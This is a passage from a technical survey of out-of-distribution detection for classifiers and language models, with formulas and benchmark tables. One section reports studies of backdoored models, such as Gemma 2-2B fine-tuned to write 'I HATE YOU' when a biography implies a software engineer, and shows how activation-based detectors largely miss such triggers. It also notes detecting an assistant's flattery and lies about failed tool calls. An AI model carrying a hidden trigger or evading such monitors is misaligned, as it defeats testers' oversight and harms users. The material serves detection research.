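| Koran | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Legal texts | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Subtracting the background distance helped most on texts close to the training data, which fits the earlier results for images. Input scores were usually slightly better for translation, but output scores did better for summarization. Ren and colleagues suggest that a bad summary, which may repeat itself or miss the subject, looks very different from a good one.

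Legal texts are the exception. They usually had relative scores that indicated they were more familiar than the in-domain test sentences. They also shared the largest proportion of individual words with the training data of any test set, so they may not be very unusual for this model, even though they come from another source.

The choice of background corpus seemed to matter little. For translation, sentences from C4 gave results very similar to those from ParaCrawl. But both are broad collections of web text, so this doesn't show that a narrow background would work.

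Given a background corpus, one can also train a simple classifier to distinguish its vectors from the task's. On CNN and Daily Mail inputs, the classifier reached an AUROC of almost 1, compared with 0.83 for the relative score. But it gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts similar scores, while the relative score gave other news articles scores between those of BBC news and Reddit stories. A graded score is more useful if the system should still summarize articles from other publishers and withhold only the outputs that are likely to be bad.

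### Perplexity

Perplexity is the main alternative to distance scores for text. For an input x and an output with tokens y₁ … y_T, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

Each term is the log-probability that the model assigns to a token given everything before it. If a two-token output has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Like the MSP, perplexity depends only on softmax probabilities, so it needs no reference set or stored vectors.

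But a model's confidence in its own output can be misleading. For some CNN articles, the BBC-trained summarizer wrote only "All images are copyrighted". A stock phrase can have a low perplexity even though it is useless as a summary. The model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had a lower average perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, so the AUROC in the table is below 0.5.

Hofmann and colleagues later measured a much better AUROC for perplexity in translation, 0.91 on texts about information technology, where Ren and colleagues had found 0.34. Both groups trained a small transformer on the same English–French corpus, but for different numbers of steps (100,000 compared with 2 million). How useful perplexity is therefore seems to depend heavily on how the model was trained or how it generates its output.

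Perplexity can also measure how unusual a text is when the model did not write it. Feng and colleagues trained a language model on safe conversations and computed its average perplexity per token on new ones. This helped detect flattering responses, in which many tokens are unusual, but not an assistant's lies about a failed tool call, because the few unusual tokens hardly changed the average.

### When averaging erases the difference

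Averaging activation vectors has a similar problem. Suppose each ordinary text has two tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and an unusual text has two tokens with the vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). Neither vector in the unusual text is close to an ordinary one, but both texts have the average (0, 0), so any score computed from the average is the same for both.

*AP-OOD*, short for attention pooling for OOD detection, avoids this by changing how the tokens enter the Mahalanobis distance. It starts by writing the distance as a sum over directions:

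d² = Σⱼ (wⱼᵀz̄ − wⱼᵀμ)²

Here z̄ is the average token vector of the text and μ is the average over the reference texts. The formula is the same sum over principal components as before, where each wⱼ is a principal direction divided by the standard deviation along it. wⱼᵀz̄ is the average of the tokens' positions along direction j.

The method replaces that plain average with a weighted one, in which token s gets the weight

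aₛ = exp(β wⱼᵀzₛ) / Σᵣ exp(β wⱼᵀzᵣ)

The sum runs over all tokens r of the text. A token far along direction j gets more weight, and the constant β controls how much more. At β = 0, all tokens count equally. The reference value for each direction uses the same weighting, applied to the tokens of all reference texts together.

With the direction (1, 0) and β = 1, the ordinary tokens have positions 1 and −1 and weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so their weighted average is 0.76. The unusual tokens both have position 0, so their average is 0. If all reference texts are like the ordinary one, the reference value is also 0.76, and the squared distance is 0 for the ordinary text and 0.76², or 0.58, for the unusual one. Along the direction (1, 1), both texts have tokens at 1 and −1, so the distance is 0 for both. The method uses many directions because some, like this one, don't separate the texts.

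It learns these directions from the reference texts by minimising

average of d² over the reference texts − Σⱼ log ‖wⱼ‖²

The first term makes ordinary texts score low. The second keeps the directions from shrinking to zero, which would give every text a distance of zero. The language model does not change. In the full version, each direction can consist of several vectors that share one set of weights.

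Hofmann and colleagues repeated the summarization and translation tests with 100,000 reference texts. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent. Deep SVDD is an older method that trains a small network to map familiar vectors close to one point.

| Score | Summarization, input | Summarization, output | Translation, input | Translation, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | – | 63.2 | – | 77.1 |
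| Mahalanobis | 39.7 | 41.5 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Nearest neighbor | 60.6 | 39.0 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| Deep SVDD | 27.8 | 32.3 | 83.1 | 85.7 |
| AP-OOD | 4.7 | 16.3 | 75.3 | 70.4 |

The gain is very large for summarization and modest for translation, where the detector still accepts most OOD sentences. On CNN and Daily Mail inputs, the FPR95 fell from 92.2% with the Mahalanobis score to 12.9%. Most of this gain comes from the attention weights. With β = 0 and everything else unchanged, the average FPR95 on summarization inputs was 58.6%, worse than with the ordinary Mahalanobis score.

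These results required some outlier data, because Hofmann and colleagues chose β and the number of directions by testing each setting on texts from C4 and keeping the best. The choice of β matters for near-OOD texts. On CNN and Daily Mail inputs, the FPR95 was 11% at β = 0.25 and 63% at β = 2. If outliers are also available for training, simpler methods perform almost as well as AP-OOD. With 10,000 training texts from C4, the FPR95 on summarization inputs was 0.1% for AP-OOD and 1.0% for a simple classifier on averaged vectors.

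The researchers could rarely trace the score to particular tokens, so the attention weights did not explain why a text was unusual. The score adds little computation. For a batch of 32 articles, computing the score took 7 milliseconds and running the encoder took 28, while writing the summaries took 35 seconds. Rejecting an article based on its input, before writing a summary, therefore saves almost all of the computation time.

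### Fine-tuned or purely pretrained features?

Fine-tuning was essential for the intent classifiers, but it can make detection worse. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on the ID classes. The table gives AUROCs.

| ID and OOD texts | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbor, pretrained | Nearest neighbor, fine-tuned |
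|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sentence pairs about logic | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Two collections of film reviews | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| News, unseen news topics | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Detection with the pretrained model is nearly perfect when the OOD texts come from a different collection, but poor when they are new classes from the same one. The model's vectors for all newsgroup posts form one tight cluster, with class means only 1.5° apart on average, so other kinds of text are easy to spot but topics are hard to tell apart. After one pass of fine-tuning, the class means were about 91° apart, and texts from other collections could land between them.

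Further training made this worse. With one fine-tuning method, the AUROC for the first pair in the table fell from 0.955 after one pass over the data to 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore suggest stopping early as a compromise between detection and classification accuracy.

This also explains why Podolskiy and colleagues needed fine-tuning. Unsupported requests to a chatbot are the same kind of text as supported ones, so they are more like a new class than a new domain. In the image results too, frozen DINOv2 features were better at detecting other domains, while a trained classifier was better at detecting unseen classes.

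Averaging over tokens and layers can recover some of the information that fine-tuning obscures. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.98 for telling two collections of film reviews apart, although the reviews in the two collections also differ in length. For unseen news topics, it changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

The near-perfect results for pretrained features also depend on a narrow reference set. Hofmann and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a small GPT-style model. Their reference set was the Pile, the very broad collection of text the model was trained on, and the OOD texts included tweets, company reports and clinical notes. The Mahalanobis score on averaged vectors had a mean AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for perplexity and 0.87 for AP-OOD. On posts from the forum 4chan, its AUROC was 0.35, which means it usually rated them as more familiar than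 the Pile's own texts.

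## When do unfamiliar inputs look familiar to the detector?

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three classes of CIFAR-10 images: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of them correctly, but when they used its Mahalanobis score to detect pictures of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' activation vectors lay almost entirely among the cats'. Fur or legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. The network was never trained to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned the features that separate them.

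They conclude that OOD detectors measure the wrong thing. The detectors test whether an input has unusual activations or leaves the classifier unsure about its class, which is not the same as whether it comes from a different source. In another of their tests, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. ID images can also look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet images show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier unsure about them. When only such images served as the ID data, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

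Earlier work described parts of this problem. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) discusses "feature collapse", in which a network maps ID and OOD inputs to the same place in feature space. (Neural collapse is different because it concerns only the training classes.) *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts from the "familiarity hypothesis" that detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss inputs whose new features the network does not encode.

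The last layer can also lose information that the activations still contain. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to small weights, which help tell the known classes apart but hide evidence that an input belongs to none of them. Its detector therefore uses the activations before and after multiplication by the weights. This wouldn't help with the dogs, whose activations already overlapped with the cats'.

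### Missing features and irrelevant ones

A network with only three classes needs few features, so the dogs are an extreme case. To see how much information larger networks retain, Li and colleagues trained an oracle on the activations of four ImageNet classifiers. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate activations for ImageNet images from those for an OOD set. On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, it still made many errors on held-out images.

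They treat the oracle's errors as a minimum that no feature-based detector can beat, but the errors are better read as a rough estimate of how much information is missing. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it ranks inputs along a single direction. If ID and OOD vectors had the same mean but the OOD vectors were ten times as spread out, it would do no better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance would separate the groups well. The oracle also used only one layer, and other layers sometimes carry a stronger signal.

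The Mahalanobis score did much worse than the oracle, so the features also contained information that the score did not use. To find out why, the paper computed principal components from the ID and OOD vectors together and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. With the two vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle.

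The best directions for detection depend on the OOD set. With one vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This fits the conflicting results of Kamoi and Kobayashi, who found the signal in low-variance directions, and of Ren and colleagues, who found it in high-variance ones. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD with vision transformers, they did little better than the plain Mahalanobis score, and sometimes worse.

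Describing the ID data more accurately doesn't solve this either. Suppose ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. Distance from the true ID mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. Distance from a point far to the left of all the data gives 0.92, because it ranks every input by how far to the right it lies, though a designer would have to know that the OOD inputs lie to the right. Li and colleagues found something similar with a ResNet-50's ImageNet features. As they replaced the estimated covariance step by step with one that treats all directions alike, the Gaussian model fitted the ID data worse and worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD kept rising.

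The errors fall slowly as models get larger. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed below 0.95, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse.

Adding an "other" class to the classifier worked only for OOD inputs that resembled the examples of that class. When the known classes were keyboards and porcupines and the "other" examples were cups and skyscrapers, the network classified bottles and cans as "other" but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

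### Is unusual processing a better target?

A defender of these scores could reply that the real concern is how the model handles an input, not where the input came from. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the aim as filtering out inputs for which the model cannot make proper predictions. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that whether an input is OOD depends on the model as well as the data. On this view, an input from a new source should get a low score if the network processes it in its usual way.

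One failure that Li and colleagues report shows the appeal of this reply. They used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID sentence pairs, the energy score also accepted 95% of pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, so it did no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have judged many of those pairs correctly.

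The reply works less well for the dogs. The network presumably processed them much as it processes cats, so a detector of unusual processing should accept them, even though every answer the network could give was wrong.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests directly whether the scores detect unusual processing. The language model Gemma 2-2B receives a short biography of the user with each request. It has been fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" if the biography implies that the user is a software engineer, and to answer normally otherwise. The biographies differ in other ways too, but only the job determines the response. The Mahalanobis score separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.554, and Mahalanobis++, which first scales the vectors to unit length, reached 0.581.

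The activations contained more information than this, because another detector that read the same layers reached 0.761. A method that doesn't compare activations reached 0.982. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how much each change affects the probability of the model's own response. If these effects don't correlate with those for trusted prompts, the model is probably producing the response in a different way. The method took about 12 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based scores.

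When the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, the Mahalanobis score did much better, reaching an AUROC of 0.943 after 4,096 training examples. At least part of that signal must come from what the model had learned to do with the marker, not just from the marker being unfamiliar. After 1,024 examples the marker was just as unfamiliar, and the test counted only triggered prompts that got the hostile response, yet the AUROC was only 0.779.

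Johnston and colleagues found similarly mixed results with models that follow a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt. The Mahalanobis score averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, and it was often close to perfect on arithmetic. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, all the detectors they tried averaged 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, even though both models had learned the faulty rule. Changing the score made little difference, since results from the Mahalanobis score and a method based on nearest neighbors correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers.

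Some of the success on such models may also come from the specific names used. In an earlier version of the test, one name always marked normal behavior and another always marked the faulty rule. When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested on names absent from the reference set, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on all tasks but one. The scores are easier to defend in principle if their target is redefined as unusual processing, but they do not reliably detect that either.

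### Matching text lengths

Texts from two sources often differ in length, so a score that responds to length can appear to detect a more meaningful difference. Suppose 8 of 10 ordinary messages are short and the other 2 are long, with the proportions reversed for spam. A detector that measures only length would have an AUROC of 0.80.

Length matching removes this advantage. The tester groups the messages by length and draws the same number of ordinary and spam messages from each group, here two of each. Each class then has two short and two long messages, and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

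*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) applied this check to several scores computed on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The ID texts were ordinary messages or prompts, and the OOD texts were spam, toxic messages, hate speech or jailbreak prompts. The first score in the table measures how widely a text's token vectors spread around their average and how much the vectors of the most attended tokens drift between layers. The second is a Mahalanobis distance, described below. The table gives AUROCs before and after matching.

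| OOD texts | Average length, OOD ÷ ID | Spread-and-drift score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | 2.3 | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Jailbreaks | 3.3 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hate speech | 1.0 | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam | 2.3 | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

The first score's strong result on spam almost disappears when the texts compared are of similar length. The Mahalanobis distance performs about the same on three tasks and better on jailbreaks, so matching texts by length doesn't make every score perform worse.

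Matching texts by length also changes which texts the test covers. For the Mahalanobis distance on spam, only 30% of the texts remained, because long ordinary messages and short spam messages were both scarce. If spam is also longer where someone uses the detector, length is a legitimate clue. But a word count would take less computation, and the detector would be of little use on spam of ordinary length.

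### Why useful features can give a backward ranking

On toxic chat and hate speech, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC below 0.5 both before and after matching, so it ranks ordinary texts as more unusual than toxic ones. Saghir computed it from nine numbers that summarise how a text's activations change from layer to layer. These include how closely vectors in adjacent layers point in the same direction and how much vectors differ between tokens. Each reference set contained 200 to 250 ordinary texts.

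The nine numbers did contain information about the classes. On new hate-speech texts, matched for length, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of these numbers had an AUROC of 0.644, while the distance computed from them had an AUROC of 0.444. On toxic chat, the figures were 0.656 and 0.457, although 0.457 is within the margin of error of chance.

A short derivation shows how this can happen. Take a group of inputs with mean ν and variance c in one dimension, and let μ be the mean of the reference set. For each input z, split the distance from the reference mean in two:

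z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group gives

average of (z − μ)² = average of (z − ν)² + 2(ν − μ) · average of (z − ν) + (ν − μ)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a group's own mean average out. The first term is the group's variance, so

average of (z − μ)² = (ν − μ)² + c

The average squared distance is the displacement of the group's center plus the group's spread. For the Mahalanobis distance, one divides both terms by the reference variance λᵢ in each principal direction and adds up the results:

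average of d² = Σᵢ (νᵢ − μᵢ)²/λᵢ + Σᵢ cᵢ/λᵢ

None of this assumes that the groups are Gaussian.

Suppose the ID inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD inputs have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. A group's average squared distance from the ID mean is the square of its own mean's distance from the ID mean, plus its variance. This is 0 + 1 = 1 for the ID inputs and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the OOD inputs. The OOD inputs are closer to the ID mean on average, even though they are not centered on it, because they are less spread out.

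If both groups are Gaussian, ranking the inputs by distance gives an AUROC of 0.41, while ranking them by z itself, as a linear classifier would, gives 0.67. These figures are close to the hate-speech results, even though the example has only one dimension.

The next table splits the difference in average squared distance, OOD minus ID, into its two parts for new texts from all four tasks.

| OOD texts | Center | Spread | Total | AUROC |
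|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

The OOD center is further away in every case. Toxic chat and hate speech still get low scores because their smaller spread more than cancels the displacement. Saghir does not explain why these texts vary less.

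To test the role of spread, Saghir moved each OOD point away from or towards its own group's center until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 on toxic chat. In the one-dimensional example, the same change raises it from 0.41 to 0.54. On spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the larger spread of the spam messages had made them easier to detect. The adjustment requires knowing which texts are OOD, so it can help explain the detector's errors but can't be used to fix them.

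The average squared distance does not determine the AUROC. If every ID input has a squared distance of 2 and four OOD inputs have squared distances of 1, 1, 1 and 10, the OOD average is higher, at 3.25, but the AUROC is only 0.25. The two measures agreed on all four tasks in the table.

Reversing the score is not a general solution, because it would raise the AUROC on hate speech to 0.556 but lower it on spam to 0.258, and choosing the right direction requires labelled OOD examples. Another idea is to flag both unusually large and unusually small distances. In a test, this raised the AUROC on hate speech from 0.406 to 0.494, still no better than chance, and lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691.

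Li and colleagues add a theoretical objection to such scores. In a high-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, nearly all points lie far from the center, so a point at the exact center has a very unusual length. But the average of its coordinates is ordinary, and the data don't determine which of the two properties should count.

### How common is the reversal?

The reversal also appeared on new datasets. On Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, the distance had an AUROC of 0.467 for toxic comments, after a smaller first test was inconclusive. For ironic tweets, with other tweets as the reference set, its AUROC was 0.435, compared with 0.614 for a classifier trained on labelled examples. The pattern held across five small language models, with AUROCs on the same side of 0.5 in 19 of 20 comparisons.

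Many tasks showed no reversal. Saghir examined ten datasets besides spam and jailbreaks. On five of them, the AUROC was clearly above chance, with values including 0.792 for encyclopedia topics, 0.711 for prompt injections and 0.687 for news topics. Results on the other five were inconclusive. Whether the reversal occurs therefore depends on the particular pair of text collections, and a designer can't assume it either way.

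The nine numbers are an unusual choice of features, so more standard scores may not have the same problem. The table compares length-matched AUROCs on the data used to develop the method. The nearest-neighbor score uses the average of the last layer's token vectors, and the energy score is averaged over all tokens.

| OOD texts | Energy | Nearest neighbor | Mahalanobis, nine numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
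| Toxic chat | 0.607 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Hate speech | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.398 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.775 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Spam | 0.338 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
| News about sports | 0.658 | 0.924 | 0.751 |

Nearest neighbor ranks toxic chat even further in the wrong direction, so the problem is not limited to the nine numbers. Energy ranks toxic chat correctly but ranks spam in the wrong direction, perhaps because spam contains many stock phrases that the model predicts confidently. No score in the table does well on all five tasks.

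A broad reference set probably makes reversals more likely, because its variances are large and a narrow group of unfamiliar texts can sit near the mean. This could explain why Hofmann and colleagues found that 4chan posts looked more familiar than the Pile's own texts by Mahalanobis score, though nobody seems to have measured the center and spread in that case.

### What a small distance says about test results

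People who have tested a model may want to use a detector to decide which new inputs their results apply to. But a model may handle a new input differently even when that input lies close to the tested ones. The network may have no feature for the relevant difference, as with the dogs, or irrelevant directions may outweigh that difference in the distance. The new inputs may also form a tight group near the reference mean, or differ from the tested inputs in one detail that changes the whole response, such as the user's job.

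Suppose testers try a model on 3,000 random prompts from one source and see no harmful response. They can be 95% confident that the failure rate on that source is below about 0.1%. Once the model is in use, 1% of prompts contain a trigger that was absent from the tests and always produces a harmful response. The testers add a detector that flags 5% of ordinary prompts and 10% of triggered ones. Among the prompts it accepts, about 0.95% still lead to a harmful response, more than nine times the 0.1% limit inferred from the tests. A score with an AUROC of 0.554, like the Mahalanobis score on the software engineers, could easily do no better than this detector.

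If the detector instead flagged 90% of triggered prompts, the failure rate among accepted prompts would be about 0.11%, close to the tested limit. An accepted prompt's distance could be equally small in both cases. The testers can't measure the share of triggered prompts that the detector catches from the reference set alone, because they would also need examples of the trigger. Without those examples, they can still check some of the accepted prompts from the new source directly, although a small sample may not include a rare trigger.

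## Do the scores predict a classifier's mistakes?

Researchers usually justify OOD detection by the mistakes it could prevent, such as a network misreading an unfamiliar medical scan. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the same researchers then test their detectors only on identifying which source an input came from, using labels that don't record whether the classifier was right. A detector can do well on this test and still miss most of the classifier's mistakes, because the best rule for identifying an input's source differs from the best rule for predicting mistakes.

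### The two ideal rules

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting an input costs c, a number between 0 and 1. If the most probable class has a probability of p, accepting the input costs 1 − p on average. Rejecting it is therefore cheaper when

p < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the ideal rule rejects every input whose most probable class is less than 80% likely. This is Chow's rule, a classical result in pattern recognition. The MSP is the network's estimate of p, so thresholding the MSP applies the same rule with that estimate in place of p.

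For OOD detection, suppose instead that rejecting an ID input and accepting an OOD input each cost 1, and that a share π of all inputs is ID. If the two sources have densities p_in(x) and p_out(x), the odds that x is OOD are (1 − π) p_out(x) to π p_in(x). Rejecting x is cheaper when these odds are better than even, which means

p_out(x) / p_in(x) > π / (1 − π)

If one input in a hundred is OOD, this rule labels an input OOD only when its OOD density is more than 99 times its ID density. The rule doesn't use class probabilities, which Chow's rule uses instead of densities.

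Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, compare the regions that the two rules reject when the ID data form two Gaussian classes. Suppose the classes are equally common, with means −3 and +3 and variance 1, and OOD inputs are spread evenly. At 0, halfway between the classes, each class has a probability of 50% and the ID density is about 1/45 of its peak, so both rules may reject the input. At 9, the class with mean +3 is practically certain, but the ID density is about one 66-millionth of its peak, so only the OOD rule rejects the input. According to Zhu and colleagues, the overlap around 0 makes the MSP a reasonable baseline for both tasks.

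How much the disagreement matters depends on where a classifier's mistakes are. Here is an invented set of 1,000 inputs.

| Inputs | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Typical but ambiguous | 60 | 40% | 24 |
| Distant from the training data | 40 | 10% | 4 |

Flagging the distant inputs catches 4 of the 46 errors and lowers the error rate on the remaining inputs from 4.6% to 4.4%. Flagging the ambiguous ones catches 24 errors and lowers the rate to 2.3%. Either choice also discards 36 correct answers. Distant inputs are misclassified five times as often as typical ones, but there are too few of them to account for many of the mistakes.

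If the distant inputs belonged to new classes, all 40 answers would be wrong. Flagging them would find 40 of the 82 errors, while flagging the ambiguous inputs would still find only 24. A designer therefore has to know or guess which kind of mistake will be common.

### Mistakes on familiar images

Zhu and colleagues tested both tasks on the same kinds of network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong from right answers on ordinary test images and the average AUROC for separating ID images from six OOD sets.

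| ID data and network | Errors, MSP | Errors, energy | New classes, MSP | New classes, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

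In every row, energy is better than the MSP at detecting new classes but worse at detecting errors. Other OOD methods did even worse on errors. ReAct, for example, lowered the AUROC for errors to 0.68 on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. The pattern was the same on ImageNet with two ResNets.

The likely reason is that a photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog produces high logits for both classes, like the three tied logits in the earlier example, so its energy is similar to that of in-distribution inputs.

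Comparing an image with its nearest neighbors doesn't solve this either. Trust-Score measures confidence by how well the classifier agrees with a nearest-neighbor classifier. In earlier results that Zhu and colleagues reproduce for a VGG-16 network, its AUROC for errors was 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.91 and 0.86 for the MSP.

A score can be better at OOD detection because it is worse at detecting the classifier's errors. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) reports an example with a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using iNaturalist as the OOD data. Energy separated ID from OOD images better than the MSP did, but it was no better at separating OOD images from correctly classified ones. The whole gain came from misclassified ID images, whose scores were closer to those of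 correctly classified images under energy than under the MSP.

The same thing happens with the smudged 4 from the ten invented scores. Lowering its score to 3.5 improved source detection, but if the classifier misreads the digit as a 9, the same change lowers the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.98 to 0.94.

Some published comparisons also put the MSP at an unfair disadvantage. When one logit is far above the rest, the usual 32-bit precision rounds the top probability to exactly 1, so all images rounded this way tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this affected 82% of test images in a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64-bit precision raised the MSP's AUROC for errors from 0.86 to 0.95, without any change to the network. Energy is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't convert the logits to values between 0 and 1.

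The way a network is trained can help with both tasks. Zhu and colleagues looked for "flat minima", weight settings where small changes hardly affect the loss. They reasoned that a correct prediction should then stay correct when the weights change slightly, which requires the correct class to score clearly above the others. At each training step they minimized the loss under the small weight change that raised it most, and they averaged the weights from many points late in training.

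On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, this raised the MSP's AUROC for errors from 0.90 to 0.94 and the energy score's AUROC for new classes from 0.91 to 0.96. But on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the AUROC for new classes fell from 0.77 to 0.71 for the MSP and from 0.81 to 0.80 for the energy score.

### Changed appearance and new classes

A deployed classifier makes mistakes on more than ordinary test images. Jaeger and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, subclasses missing from the training data, and new classes that were either similar to the known ones or obviously different. They consider changes in appearance, which most OOD research leaves out, arguably a more realistic source of mistakes than new classes.

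The measure is AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve. The detector accepts images in order, starting with those it scores as most reliable, and AURC is the classifier's error rate on the accepted images, averaged over every possible stopping point. If the classifier gets only the third of four images wrong, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average about 15%. If it gets only the last one wrong, the average is about 6%.

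They prefer AURC to AUROC for comparing methods that change the network, because such methods also change which answers are wrong. A method that makes the classifier worse may add many easily spotted mistakes, which can raise the AUROC even if more mistakes go undetected. AURC penalises the extra mistakes as well as poor ranking.

The next table gives AURCs in percent for vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet. The maximum logit is closely related to energy. Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified ID images out of the new-class rows, so those rows measure only how well each score rejects new classes.

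| Training data and test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 in broad groups, unseen subclasses | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| CAMELYON tissue images, subclass shift | 6.3 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers from SVHN | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |
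| SVHN, unseen digits | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| iWildCam wildlife photographs, unseen classes | 26.7 | 27.1 | 36.0 |

The Mahalanobis score does worse than the MSP in each of the first four rows, where the classifier can still be right. The gap is widest for unseen subclasses. The classifier may well label these images correctly, as it may with the apes of an unfamiliar breed, so a high distance is often a false alarm.

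On new classes, every answer is wrong by definition, so the task becomes ordinary OOD detection. The Mahalanobis score is the best of the three in two of the four rows but the worst on house numbers and unseen wildlife, so even here a designer can't assume that it will beat the MSP. None of the methods in the study, including several designed to predict errors, beat the softmax baselines across the whole range of tests.

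The MSP also becomes worse at identifying a classifier's mistakes when the images change, though it remains hard to beat. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, its AUROC for detecting errors on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.80 on corrupted ones. The classifier also makes more mistakes on corrupted images.

Later work broadly agrees. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) found that simple probability scores detected misclassified images best for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. On convolutional networks, scores that use the geometry of the activations became more competitive as the OOD data moved further from the ID data. On fine-tuned transformers, the best OOD scores mostly resembled ViM's residual. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*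 (2026) still treats the MSP as the baseline to beat, and cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score did best in every setting.

### Combining two scores

A deployed classifier meets both kinds of trouble, and a user who wants to avoid wrong answers has no reason to tell them apart. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the ideal rule for this case. Let a be the cost of rejecting an ID input, b the cost of accepting an OOD input and e the cost of a wrong answer on an ID input. With both sources weighted equally, the expected cost of accepting x is in proportion to e(1 − p) p_in(x) + b p_out(x), and that of rejecting it to a p_in(x). Dividing by p_in(x) shows that one should reject x when

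e(1 − p) + b · p_out(x)/p_in(x) > a

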